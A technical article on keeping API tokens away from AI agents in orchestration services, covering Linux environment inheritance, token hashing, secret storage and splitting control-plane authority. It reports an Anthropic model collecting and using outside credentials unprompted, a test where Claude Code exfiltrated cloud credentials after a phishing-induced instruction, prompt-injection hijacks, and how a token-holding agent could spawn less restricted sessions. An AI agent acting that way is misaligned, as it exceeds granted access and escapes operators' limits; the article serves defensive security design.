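# Least-privilege API tokens for services that launch AI agents

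## The credentials in an agent orchestration service and why agents should not hold them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and executing code to carry out a task. Organisations that run many agents use an orchestration service to create, schedule, steer and stop agent sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic sell such services, and an organisation can also write its own. Other programs control the service by sending requests to its API. The service decides whether to accept a request by checking a secret string sent with it, so anyone who obtains the string can launch agents, give them instructions and read what they have done.

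Agents make that secret hard to guard because they run code, which can read any secret within its reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a page of guidance for customers, warns that code an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network of its environment. The general remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the authority its job requires. In an orchestration service, the programs the service starts need this limit most.

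### The path of one request

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about the company's hosted service, divides a running agent into three components. The session is the log of everything that has happened. The harness is the program that calls the model and passes on its tool calls to be run. The sandbox is the isolated container, virtual machine or account in which the agent's code runs. Customers who supply their own sandbox also need a worker (OpenAI calls it an "executor"), a process that connects the sandbox to the orchestration service and runs the tool calls in the sandbox. In OpenAI's *Architecture*, the chain starts with the customer's own application, which submits tasks and receives results.

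Suppose that an application wants an agent to fix a bug in some code, and that the customer supplies the sandbox. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The application asks the control API to create a session. It attaches a control-plane token, a credential that can create, steer, read or delete agent sessions. With OpenAI's service the token travels in a header of the web request, after the words "Authorization: Bearer". The same request sets the agent's model, instructions, tools and environment.
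2. The worker connects to the service and presents a worker key, a weaker credential that only lets a worker connect or fetch work. OpenAI and Anthropic each call theirs an environment key. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes, the new session waits in a queue until a worker claims it. The queued item can also carry a session token, valid for that session only, which the worker uses in place of the environment key.
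3. The harness sends the instructions and the history so far to the language model, and the model returns either text or a tool call. A model-provider key authorises and pays for each of these exchanges. An organisation that runs its own harness has to supply this key. Where OpenAI runs the harness, OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* has the customer grant the application's key a permission for model calls alongside its permissions for sessions, so one secret does both jobs.
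4. The worker runs the tool call, for example a command that executes the tests, inside the sandbox and returns the output. The command runs locally and needs no credential from the orchestration service, though it may need one for an outside system such as a code repository.
5. The harness and the model repeat the exchange until the task is finished. The application follows the progress, sends further input if it has any, and collects the result, using the control-plane token throughout.

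Only the worker key or the session token should be near the sandbox. OpenAI tells customers to keep the application's key outside it, and acknowledges that agent-generated code can read the environment key, which only permits connecting environments. Anthropic similarly tells customers to keep their Anthropic API key off the machine that hosts the worker, because an agent's tool calls could read it there.

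Before adopting this separation, Anthropic ran the session, harness and sandbox together in one container. The agent could edit files directly, and the engineers did not have to design boundaries between services. But untrusted code written by the model was in the same place as the service's credentials, and if the container failed, the session was lost. When the engineers moved the harness out, sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use, and the median time to a first response fell by roughly 60 percent. Anthropic measured the whole redesign, not the credential change alone, but the result does not support the objection that keeping credentials away from code must slow agents down.

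### Bearer tokens, scope and audience

The credentials in this path are generally bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for sending such tokens, defines one as a token that its possessor can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", without having to prove control of a cryptographic key. OAuth is a system for granting programs limited access to resources, but Jones and Hardt wrote their method to cover bearer tokens from any source, and it fits an API key that a developer has copied from a dashboard. Because a stolen bearer token is identical to the owner's, they call preventing leaks the primary security consideration and base all their more specific advice on it.

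An issuer can limit a token by its scope and its audience. The scope is the list of operations the token permits. Each issuer defines its own scopes because no central registry exists, so a permission such as OpenAI's "api.agents.write" has no meaning on another company's servers. When a valid token lacks the scope for a request, the server should refuse with the error "insufficient_scope". The audience is the service the token was issued for, and no other service should accept it. Jones and Hardt recommend naming the audience inside the token to prevent what they call token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one server and uses it on another that accepts it by mistake.

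Restricting a token's scope and audience limits the harm a thief can do with it, but does not identify who is using it. Even if the scope is perfectly chosen, an agent that finds the token in a file can use it as well as the application that owns it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. When something does go wrong, investigators also have fewer programs to examine, because fewer held the privilege. They offered the principle as a warning that a design violating it deserves careful review, not as an absolute rule. Neither reason depends on a program being malicious,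 so the principle applies to a well-behaved agent too. The agent in the example above has to change some code and run the tests, which doesn't require the authority to create sessions or to buy model calls in its own name.

A program can still benefit from a token after losing access to it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic case, a nearly true story from a commercial time-sharing company. The operators let the company's compiler write to its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

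A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and no way to specify which one to use for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler an extra permission.

An agent is in much the same position. Its operator gives it access to a repository or an account, and it then reads web pages, bug reports and emails from people who lack that access. If it follows an instruction in one of them, it acts with the operator's authority. Any program that performs privileged operations at an agent's request can also become a deputy. This includes a credential-injecting proxy, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to an approved outgoing request. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which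 describes how the company secured its own agent workflows, notes that an agent under an attacker's influence can do harm without any secrets, for instance by flooding a project with pointless reports. Keeping a token out of the sandbox prevents its theft, but the program that holds the token still needs rules about what it will do for an agent.

### Why the control-plane token is a special case

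Most stolen credentials give an attacker access to something that already exists, such as a database or a mailbox, but a control-plane token also lets the attacker create new agents. Anthropic writes that in its early single-container design, an attacker who obtained the tokens could "spawn fresh, unrestricted sessions" and delegate work to them.

An operator sets many of an agent's limits in the request that creates its session. One sample request in OpenAI's documentation lists the tools an agent may use and allows it at most four subagents at a time. These settings apply only to that session. An agent with the control-plane token can create another session and choose its settings. The new session might have more tools or a looser network policy, and stopping the old session may not stop the new one. Only limits that the service enforces on the whole account, such as a spending cap, would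 still apply.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem in shared computers. They argued that to learn whether a user can access a file, one must check the user's present permission, whether the user can change that permission, and whether the user can change the rule about who may change it. An operator who reviews an agent's session settings and finds them strict has checked only the present permission. If the agent can read the control-plane token, it can get around those settings by requesting a new session.

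The token also gives access to other people's sessions. Its holder can read them, send instructions to agents that are already running, and delete sessions along with the records they contain.

Anthropic calls giving the agent a narrowly scoped token an obvious mitigation but declines to rely on it, arguing that whoever chooses the scope has to guess what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. Its engineers instead made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. The argument is convincing for the control-plane token, because the sandbox has no use for that token at any scope. It does not apply to a worker on a customer's own machine, which has to authenticate itself somehow, so both companies give that worker a key with few permissions. Anthropic's *Security model* accordingly advises customers who run untrusted code to set up a separate environment, with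 its own key, for each group of users that must be kept isolated from the others.

### Two routes to exposure

Attackers can steal secrets within an agent's reach, usually through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. GitHub's examples of such material include web pages and repository issues. An agent with command-line access could then search the machine's configuration files and logs for secrets and publish them on the web or hide them in a public comment. The attack was even easier in Anthropic's single-container design. The company notes that an injection against its model, Claude, "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment."

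A malicious instruction can also come through a legitimate user. InfoQ (2026) reports on a controlled test at Anthropic in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking the user's identity gives little protection in such a case, because the deceived user is entitled to make the request. This figure does not measure how often employees fall for such messages.

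Model developers have had real success in training their models to resist injection. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1 percent of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Anthropic also says that such defences influence what an agent tends to do without limiting what it is able to do.

The other route needs no attacker, because an agent that cannot finish its task with the access it has may look for credentials on its own. SecurityWeek describes a misconfigured security evaluation in which an Anthropic model collected and used credentials from an outside party's system, which it treated as part of the exercise. Designers at GitHub plan for such behaviour by assuming from the start that an agent will try to read and write things it should not.

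An agent may expose a token because hostile text told it to or because it went looking for credentials on its own. The first measure against both is to keep the token out of the sandbox. As Anthropic observes, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause would have been a user, an attacker or a model's own "creative" path. Filtering hostile text does not stop an agent that looks for credentials unprompted.

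### An illustrative service

The following example is hypothetical, including its figures. A company runs its own orchestration service on one server, which handles 200 agent sessions a day, averaging 45 minutes each. The service uses one control-plane token for every operation on every session, and one model-provider key with a monthly spending limit of $50,000. Both secrets are stored in the server's process environment, the named text values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts and that its child programs inherit by default.

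The sessions total 150 hours of agent work a day, so about six agents are running at any moment if the sessions are spread evenly over day and night. Each agent needs authority over its own session at most. The control-plane token gives its holder authority over all six sessions, the stored records of earlier sessions (some 6,000 a month, if the company deletes none) and any new session the holder starts. The provider key lets its holder spend whatever remains of its 50,000-dollar limit. Someone who steals only the control-plane token can also spend that money by starting new agents, because the harness uses the same provider key to pay for them. Once the budget is gone, the company's own agents stop too.

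Even a low rate of successful injection could expose this company's credentials. If every session met one attempt, and attempts succeeded at the 0.1 percent rate that Anthropic reports for the benchmark, about six sessions a month would follow an attacker's instructions. The actual number could be lower because most sessions would probably meet no attack, or higher because a determined attacker would try more than once. Not every successful attack would target credentials. But if the agents' code can read the server's process environment, one attack that did would obtain both secrets, and the copies would still work after the 45 minutes were over.

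## How secrets in a process environment reach an agent, and where to store them instead

The agents in the example can reach both of the company's secrets because of how Linux starts programs. Developers put secrets in the process environment to keep them out of the source code and let one program use different keys on different machines. That was reasonable when a server launched only programs its developers had chosen. A server that launches agents also runs code that a language model has just written, possibly after reading a stranger's bug report.

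### How Linux copies an environment, and who can read it

A Linux process, or running program, launches another program by copying itself with the system call fork. The copy then calls execve, which replaces it with the new program. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, a forked child "inherits a copy of its parent's environment". The caller of execve can choose the new program's environment, but most programming libraries pass on the caller's own unless the developer supplies another, so secrets spread by default. If the worker starts a shell, the shell starts a test suite, and the tests load a package from the internet, the code in that package has the control-plane token too. Because each child has its own copy, deleting the token from the server's environment does not remove it from the children's.

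A process can also read an environment it did not inherit. On Linux, the file `/proc/<pid>/environ` holds the environment of the process with that ID. As Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) explains, the kernel controls access to this file with a ptrace check, which it also uses for debuggers. Roughly, a reader passes if it runs under the same user and group accounts as the target, or if it has an administrator's privilege to inspect other processes. Many Linux distributions also restrict debugging between unrelated processes, but the usual setting does not block reading this file. An agent running under the server's account can therefore read the server's environment even if the server launched it with an empty one.

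Some programs read a token at startup and then unset the variable so that children launched afterwards do not inherit it. But according to the Linux man-pages, the `environ` file shows the environment as it was when the program started, without later changes, so the original token may stay readable for as long as the server runs. A program can prevent this by pointing the file at another area of its memory. It can also declare itself "non-dumpable", which stops ordinary processes under the same account from inspecting it. Neither measure affects the copies its children already have.

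GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, has no trust boundary between the programs in a job by default. According to GitHub, authentication tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process in the virtual machine can see. In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that the security engineer Aonan Guan, assisted by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, had hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub running in GitHub Actions. He used a prompt injection method he calls "Comment and Control". GitHub's newer agent workflows run the agent in its own container.

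### Other places where the value appears

A secret in an environment tends to leave copies elsewhere, and these can outlast the process.

Secrets in a process environment can leak through logs. A developer who prints the whole environment to debug a failed launch writes every secret in it to a file. An agent can expose the same secrets by running a command that lists its environment variables. The output becomes part of the session record, and the harness sends it to the model provider with the next call. It may also enter a monitoring system. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can export records of its activity, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a snippet of each tool's output among the exported details. The export is off by default. When it is on, Codex withholds the text of users' prompts unless the operator opts in, but OpenAI mentions no such protection for tool output. Claude Code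 writes session transcripts to disk unless `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` is set.

Crash dumps carry a similar risk. When a server crashes, the operating system may save a copy of the server's memory to help engineers find the fault. That copy includes the environment and any secrets the server had loaded from elsewhere. Engineers may then attach the file to a ticket or send it to a vendor.

Docker, a container system, stores the variables an operator sets for a container in its metadata, where anyone who can query the Docker service can read them. Variables that a developer sets while building a container image are included in the image, so everyone who downloads it receives them. OpenAI tells customers not to embed keys in images, source code or logs. Builds can also pick up secrets by accident. To prevent this, ClaudeAgentSDK's *Environment Variables & Secrets*, the documentation of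 a library for controlling Claude agents, describes a rule that the library reads the environment only while the program runs, so a release cannot contain a value from the machine that built it.

Configuration files hold many of the secrets that never enter an environment. Codex stores a user's login details in the operating system's credential store or in a plaintext file named `auth.json`, which OpenAI's *Authentication* tells users to treat like a password. An agent that runs with the user's home directory can usually open such a file. Operators can also expose files by making a host directory available in the sandbox. Guidance for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, advises against giving an agent live access to a directory that holds secrets or credentials, and recommends a copy when in doubt. A copy or a read-only directory protects the originals from changes, but the agent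 can still read any secrets in it.

### Correcting the launch call

In the company's first version, the server starts a worker for each session using Python's default call for starting a process. The harness stays inside the server, so the worker only runs tool calls and needs neither of the two secrets.

```python
import subprocess

# The server's environment holds CONTROL_PLANE_TOKEN
# and MODEL_PROVIDER_KEY.
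subprocess.run(["/opt/agent/worker", "--session", session_id])
```

Because the call does not specify an environment, the Python worker inherits the server's environment, and the agent's code receives both values. This fault is easy to miss in review because no secret appears in the code.

**An environment built from an allowlist.** The first correction supplies a complete environment that contains only what the worker needs:

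```python
agent_env = {
    "PATH": "/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin",
    "HOME": "/srv/agent/home",
    "LANG": "C.UTF-8",
    "SESSION_TOKEN": session_token,
}
subprocess.run(
    ["/opt/agent/worker", "--session", session_id],
    env=agent_env,
)
```

The developer could instead copy the server's environment and delete the two secrets by name, but if a colleague later adds a third secret and forgets to extend the list, the agent will inherit it. With an allowlist, forgetting a variable usually causes a tool to fail, which prompts someone to investigate. Bernstein, a program that launches command-line coding agents, uses an allowlist for this reason. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* warns that without one, every agent would inherit database addresses, build-system tokens and all the operator's API keys, any of which could end up in a prompt, a web request or a commit message.

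The worker still runs under the server's account, so its code can read the server's original environment through `/proc` and open any file the server can open, including a configuration file that contains the same two secrets. With the new `HOME` value, ordinary tools don't use the server's home directory by default, but the worker can still access it. If the launched program included the harness, the allowlist would also have to include a credential for model calls, which the agent's code could read too.

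**A separate user account.** The next version runs the worker under an account named `agent`, which owns none of the server's files:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["/opt/agent/worker", "--session", session_id],
    env=agent_env,
    cwd="/srv/agent/work",
    user="agent", group="agent", extra_groups=[],
)
```

The kernel now blocks the agent's code from reading the server's environment because the two run under different accounts. Without the empty list of extra groups, the agent's process could keep the server's group memberships, one of which might grant access to Docker or a protected directory. The server needs administrative privileges to change accounts this way, and granting them is a poor trade if it didn't already have them. A small separate launcher or the system's service manager can hold those privileges instead.

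This version still exposes files that every account can read, such as a carelessly created log, and services that accept any connection from the same machine. By default, Linux also lets every account see the arguments of running commands, so the launch call must not pass a secret as an argument. The session identifier in the example is safe to pass this way only if it can't be used as a credential.

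About six agents run at once in the example, and if they all use the `agent` account, each can also read the other five session tokens through `/proc`. A separate account for each session would fix this, but the server would then have to create and clean up 200 accounts a day.

**A separate container or virtual machine.** A container has its own view of processes and files, so the agent's code cannot see the server or the other sessions at all unless the operator shares something with it:

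```python
subprocess.run(
    ["docker", "run", "--rm", "--user", "10001:10001",
     "--env", "SESSION_TOKEN", "agent-worker",
     "--session", session_id],
    env={"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "SESSION_TOKEN": session_token},
)
```

Docker does not pass the host's environment variables into a container unless the operator asks it to. Here the operator passes only the session token, by name, so that its value does not appear in the command's arguments. The agent's code can still read the token, which is acceptable because the token is valid only for that session.

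This version leaves three openings. Anyone who controls Docker effectively controls the host, so the operator must keep Docker's control socket out of the container. The containers also share the host's kernel, and a flaw in it could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates code better, but it starts more slowly and uses more memory. On a cloud platform, code in a container or a virtual machine may be able to request credentials from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that hands out tokens for the machine's own account. The operator should block that address or give the machine an account with no permissions.

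Anthropic's hosted service went through the same change on a larger scale when it gave up its single-container design. Anthropic says it started with one container because earlier models could not work across several execution environments. Under that design, an engineer who wanted to know why a session had frozen had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data, so in practice the team could not debug the session.

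Like the last version of the launch code, Anthropic's design separates the agent's code from the shared environment instead of filtering that environment. Anthropic does not report any token theft under the old design, so its security case for the new one is based on what an attacker could have done.

### Secrets the server checks and secrets it presents

The company stores its two secrets the same way, although the server uses them differently. An application sends the control-plane token to the server, which checks it. The server sends the provider key to the model provider with each call.

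A server that only checks a token does not have to keep it. It can keep a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse:

```python
import hashlib, hmac, secrets

def digest(token):
    return hashlib.sha256(token.encode()).hexdigest()

token = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)   # given to the application once
stored = digest(token)              # all that the server keeps

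def is_valid(presented):
    return hmac.compare_digest(digest(presented), stored)
```

The server hashes the token in each request and compares the result with the stored hash. The comparison takes about the same time wherever the two values first differ, so an attacker cannot learn anything from the delay. An agent that reads the stored hash cannot use it as a token, because the server would hash it again and get a different result.

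This works only if the token is long and random. The code draws 32 random bytes, so there are 2<sup>256</sup> (about 10<sup>77</sup>) possible tokens. An attacker who had the hash and tried a trillion tokens a second would need about 10<sup>57</sup> years on average to find the right one. At the same speed, the attacker could try all of the roughly 209 billion eight-letter lowercase passwords in a fifth of a second. Passwords therefore need deliberately slow hash functions, but a fast one is adequate for a random token.

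Hashing protects only the stored copy of a token. The plaintext token still passes through the server's memory with every request, and a log that records request headers will capture it. An attacker who can overwrite the stored hash can replace it with the hash of a token they chose. The application that sends the token must also keep it in a usable form, preferably on another machine. This last problem is the main one for customers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's hosted services, because the vendor checks the key and the customer has to send it.

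The company cannot store only a hash of its provider key, because the model provider requires the key itself. Some process must be able to recover the plaintext wherever the key is stored.

### Storage for a secret that must stay usable

The options differ mainly in who can read the secret and in whether a program that the server launches receives it automatically.

| Storage | Who can read the secret | Passed on at launch? |
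|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Processes under the same account, and all descendants that inherit it | Yes, by default |
| File with restricted permissions | Processes under the owner's account | No |
| systemd credential | Processes under the service's account | No; a child inherits only the file's location |
| Inherited file descriptor | The process that receives it, and any child it passes it to | Only if the launcher leaves it open |
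| Secrets manager | Any process that can log in to the manager | No |

An administrator of the machine can defeat every one of these, so an agent must never run with administrative privileges on the server.

The simplest improvement on an environment variable is to store the key in a file that the server's account owns and no other account can read. An agent then cannot open the file unless it runs under the server's account. The key no longer appears in listings of the environment, although it remains in plaintext on the disk and in any backup. The server can also reread the file when the key changes, without a restart.

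systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, can deliver the file more carefully. The company would describe its server like this:

```ini
[Service]
User=orchestrator
LoadCredential=provider-key:/etc/orchestrator/provider-key
ExecStart=/opt/orchestrator/server
```

The original file can belong to the administrator alone. When the service starts, systemd places a copy in a temporary directory that the `orchestrator` account can read and puts the directory's location in an environment variable. It removes the copy when the service stops. systemd can also encrypt the original with a key tied to the machine's security chip, so a stolen disk or backup does not reveal the secret. An agent that inherits the environment learns where the copy is, but whether it can open the copy depends on the account the agent runs under.

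A file descriptor is a numbered handle to an open file or data channel. A launcher can write a secret into a channel and give the receiving program the handle. The program reads the secret once and closes the channel, so the secret never has a name in the file system. This suits a short-lived credential for one process. The launcher must close the handle in every other child process, which Python does by default. Codex accepts a login token this way, through its standard input. However, the usual command takes the token from an environment variable, and Codex then caches its login details, so using a channel adds little protection if both ends also store the secret elsewhere.

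A secrets manager is a separate service that encrypts stored secrets, checks the identity of each program that requests one, and logs the request. It makes keys much easier to replace, and the log helps investigators after a leak. However, the server must prove its identity to the manager. If it does so with a password in its environment, that password is exposed just as the original secret was. If the manager instead identifies the whole machine, agent code on that machine can request the secret too.

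Many deployment tools fetch a value from a secrets manager and place it in the program's environment before launch, which often undoes the benefit of using the manager. OpenAI recommends a secrets manager for long-lived credentials but warns that "injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to agent-generated code". The server should instead fetch the key itself and hold it in memory.

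Codex lets its operator name a command that prints a token for model calls, so the token need not appear in the environment. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives a default refresh interval of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. But if the agent can run the same command under the same account, it can get a token too.

A sensible arrangement for the example company would be to hash the control-plane token, deliver the provider key to the server as a systemd credential, and run each agent in its own container. The server's environment would then contain no usable secret.

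### Filters in current coding agents

Codex and Claude Code have the same launch problem as the company, but within a single program. Each needs a credential to call a model and starts shells to run the commands the model proposes. Both vendors provide a filter between the program and those shells.

In Codex, the `shell_environment_policy` settings determine which environment variables are passed on. The `inherit` setting can be `all`, which passes on every variable, `none`, which passes on nothing, or `core`, which passes on a small set. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) lists that set as `PATH`, `HOME` and `TERM`. The operator can then exclude variables by name pattern, keep only those that match a list, and set others explicitly. The default is `all`. According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), this surprises many developers who expect the sandbox to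 remove everything.

A second filter removes any variable whose name contains "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN", regardless of case. It would catch both of the company's secrets, but only because of their names. If the company renamed its provider key `MODEL_CREDENTIAL`, the filter would let it through. Vaughan adds patterns for variables that the automatic filter misses, including `PGPASSWORD`, which holds a database password, and `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains one.

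The filter also removes variables that tools need. Vaughan recounts a user's report that programs relying on `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` stopped with an "authentication failed" message and no sign that Codex had removed the variable. The filter even catches `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, a performance setting for a text-processing library, because its name contains "TOKEN". Adding a variable to the operator's list of ones to keep does not restore it, because the filter runs before the operator's own rules. An irritated developer may switch the whole filter off.

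Vaughan says the name filter is on by default. OpenAI lists the setting that disables it, `ignore_default_excludes`, without giving its default value, so an operator who relies on the filter should set the value explicitly.

Two other Codex features can let a secret bypass these rules. The first is the login shell, which runs the user's startup scripts. According to the Linux man-pages, these scripts may add variables to the shell's environment, so a script that exports an API key can restore it after Codex has filtered it out. Codex allows login shells by default, and OpenAI describes disabling them as optional hardening. The second is the shell snapshot, a saved copy of the environment that speeds up repeated commands. It is also on by default, and Vaughan warns that it keeps API keys on disk in plaintext. Removing a variable from a command's environment does not erase that file.

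A stricter configuration starts from nothing and closes both:

```toml
allow_login_shell = false

[features]
shell_snapshot = false

[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "none"
ignore_default_excludes = false
set = { PATH = "/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin", HOME = "/srv/agent/home" }
```

Claude Code's filter is off unless the operator sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. When on, it removes Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials, credentials embedded in package registry URLs, and any other variable it recognises as a credential from the environment of subprocesses. Anthropic's description of the setting does not list the variable names in that last group, so an operator with unusual names has to test whether the filter removes them. The main Claude Code process keeps its credentials for model calls.

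On Linux, the same setting runs shell commands in a separate process namespace, which prevents them from reading the environments of host processes through `/proc`. This fixes the weakness that the allowlist in the launch example left. The commands can no longer see or stop host processes, which may inconvenience a developer who wants the agent to restart a server. Anthropic's version for GitHub Actions turns the setting on automatically when an operator lets it accept users without write access to the repository.

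Claude Code also has an allowlist for one kind of child process, local servers that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. When `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV` is set to 1, each server receives a basic environment and the variables its own configuration names, and nothing else from the user's shell. By design, Claude Code passes one credential to shell commands, a token that lets a script prove it belongs to the current session. Exposing this token is much less serious than exposing an API key because Claude Code issues a new one for each session.

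None of these filters hides files. Cloud credentials, which Claude Code gave away in Anthropic's phishing test, are often stored in a file in the user's home directory. Codex can deny an agent access to chosen files. OpenAI's example is a rule that blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep keys. Like the variable filter, this rule depends on names, so it would miss a key in a file called `settings.txt`.

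## Splitting the orchestration API's authority among separate tokens

Hashing the control-plane token protects the server's copy, but the applications that call the server still hold the token itself. The company can reduce what a thief gains from compromising one of these applications by replacing the single token with several, each granting only the permissions one component needs.

### Dividing the operations

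The work goes in four steps:

1. List every operation the API offers. The route definitions in the server's code are the best source, because written documentation may omit debugging and clean-up operations.
2. List every component that calls the API, including dashboards and scheduled scripts. Request logs help to find forgotten callers, though a month of logs will miss a job that runs once a quarter.
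3. Grant each component only the operations it needs, and have the server refuse everything else. A new operation then stays closed until someone assigns it.
4. Restrict each grant to particular objects, such as the sessions that one application created, or a single session.

Suppose that the company's 200 daily sessions come from a bug fixer that starts 120, a documentation writer that starts 60 and a support tool that starts 20. The company has also moved its containers to machines of their own. On each machine, a worker claims sessions from a shared queue and starts a container for each one, passing in only that session's token. A tool runner inside the container uses the session token to fetch tool calls and return their results. The four steps might then produce this table:

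| Operation | Application | Worker | Session | Observer | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a session | In its own name | No | No | No | No |
| Send input to a session | Own sessions | No | No | No | No |
| Read messages and results | Own sessions | No | No | No | No |
| Read status, duration and cost | Own sessions | No | No | All sessions | All sessions |
| Stop a session | Own sessions | No | No | No | All sessions |
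| Delete a session's record | No | No | No | No | All sessions |
| Claim a queued session | No | One queue | No | No | No |
| Fetch tool calls and return results | No | No | Own session | No | No |
| Issue and revoke tokens, change limits | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The observer is a monitoring dashboard, which needs access to how long a session has run, such as three hours, but not to what the agent wrote in it. An administrator can get around the refusals on its own token by issuing a new application token and using that. The refusals still prevent accidents, and issuing the token leaves a record.

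A server can check both the operation and the object in a few lines:

```python
def allowed(token, operation, target):
    return operation in token.operations and all(
        getattr(target, field) == value
        for field, value in token.limits.items()
    )
```

The bug fixer's token would carry the limit `{"application": "bug-fixer"}`, and a session token would carry its session's identifier. When an application creates a session, the server has to take the application's name from the token and ignore any name in the request. When a request lists sessions, the server has to check every session in the result against the token's limit.

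This function treats an empty set of limits as matching every target, so a token issued without limits by mistake works on all sessions. The code that issues tokens should therefore create one without limits only for the observer or the administrator.

### What one stolen token reaches

With about six sessions running at any moment and 6,000 stored each month, the split changes the loss from a single theft as follows:

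| Stolen token | Running sessions | Records stored each month | New sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original control-plane token | All, about 6 | All 6,000 | Yes |
| Bug fixer's token | About 4 | 3,600 | Yes, as the bug fixer |
| Support tool's token | Usually 1 or none | 600 | Yes, as the support tool |
| Worker key | Newly queued ones, up to 200 a day | None | No |
| Session token | 1 | None | No |
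| Observer's token | Status and cost only | Status and cost only | No |
| Administrator's token | All, by issuing another token | All 6,000, the same way | Yes, the same way |

Splitting the authority helps most where agents run. By the earlier estimate, about six sessions a month might follow an attacker's instructions. Just one of them is enough to expose everything if the agent can reach the original token. When the agent can reach only its session token, the attacker gains authority only over a session that the attacker's text already controls.

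The worker key is the weak point of the new arrangement. Its holder cannot create anything with it, but can claim sessions from the queue, read the tool calls in them and send back made-up results. The company should keep the key outside the containers, and could also give each application its own queue. Someone who stole a key from the support tool's machines could then reach at most 20 sessions a day, but idle machines in one queue could no longer take work from another.

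The administrator's token is still as powerful as the old single token. But a person needs it only occasionally, so it can be kept off the server and the worker machines.

### OpenAI's application key and environment key

In OpenAI's Agents API, the application's key has one permission for model calls and two for session operations, `api.agents.read` and `api.agents.write`. OpenAI adds two more only if the application manages vaults.

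These permissions are coarser than the rows of the table above. A dashboard could probably work with the read permission alone, though it would presumably have access to session content as well as status. The write permission appears to cover both creating and steering sessions. To separate applications, a customer can follow OpenAI's advice and create a dedicated project for each application or workload.

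The customer creates the environment key in OpenAI's dashboard and sets all its other permissions to "None". The worker presents this key with an environment ID. Each session has its own ID and needs its own worker. Agent code can access both the key and the ID because they are in the sandbox, but the key can only be used to connect environments.

OpenAI does not state whether one environment key can connect the sandboxes of several sessions. It probably can, because the customer can create the key before the session exists, and the described set-up only requires it to belong to the same organisation, project and user or service account as the session. If one key does work across sessions, agent code that learned another session's environment ID might be able to connect in place of that session's sandbox, receive its commands and return false results. The second connection might fail if the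 first is still open, but the set-up instructions do not say. A cautious operator would use a separate service account for each group of users that must stay apart, and would keep environment IDs out of shared logs.

### The queue key and session secret in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, splits authority among the customer's Claude API key, an environment key for one queue, and a single-session secret that a queued item can carry.

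The API key is the control-plane token here. The service's request limits would do little to stop a thief who had it. Anthropic's *Reference* gives a limit of 300 create requests a minute for a whole organisation. That is up to 18,000 an hour, or 90 times what the example company starts in a day, although the organisation's spending limit would also apply. However, the API key cannot generate an environment key. A person has to do that in Anthropic's web console, even for an environment that a program created through the API.

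According to Anthropic, the environment key authorises a worker to poll its queue and submit results back to sessions. Anthropic's API reference *Work* lists operations to poll for an item, acknowledge it, report that work on it continues, stop it, fetch its details and list all items. Each item identifies its session. Anthropic's ready-made worker calls these operations automatically, so the environment key presumably authorises most or all of them. If it does, someone who stole the key could also list the sessions in the queue and force them to stop.

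Because of this reach over a shared pool, Anthropic advises giving each group of users its own environment. The session secret is narrower, but the service requires it for memory stores, which hold information that agents keep between sessions. The memory endpoints reject the environment key, and they also reject writes made with the session's own secret if the operator attached the store as read-only.

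Where the customer runs the worker determines which of these credentials agent code can read. In Anthropic's quickstart, the customer exports the environment key on the same machine that runs the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's reason for keeping the API key off that machine applies equally to the environment key.

Separate sandboxes do not fix this if each contains the same key. Sprites' *Claude Managed Agents*, a sandbox provider's set-up guide, starts a new sandbox for every session and describes the environment key as the only credential the tool runner needs. The set-up code writes the key to a file, loads it into the runner's environment and deletes the file. This keeps the key off the disk and out of process listings, but the runner still has it, and commands it starts under the same account can probably read it. An agent in one sandbox could not open another session's files, but with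 the key it could claim that user's next session from the queue. A safer version would keep the environment key outside the sandboxes, with the worker that claims the sessions, and send each sandbox only the session secret, when the queue item carries one.

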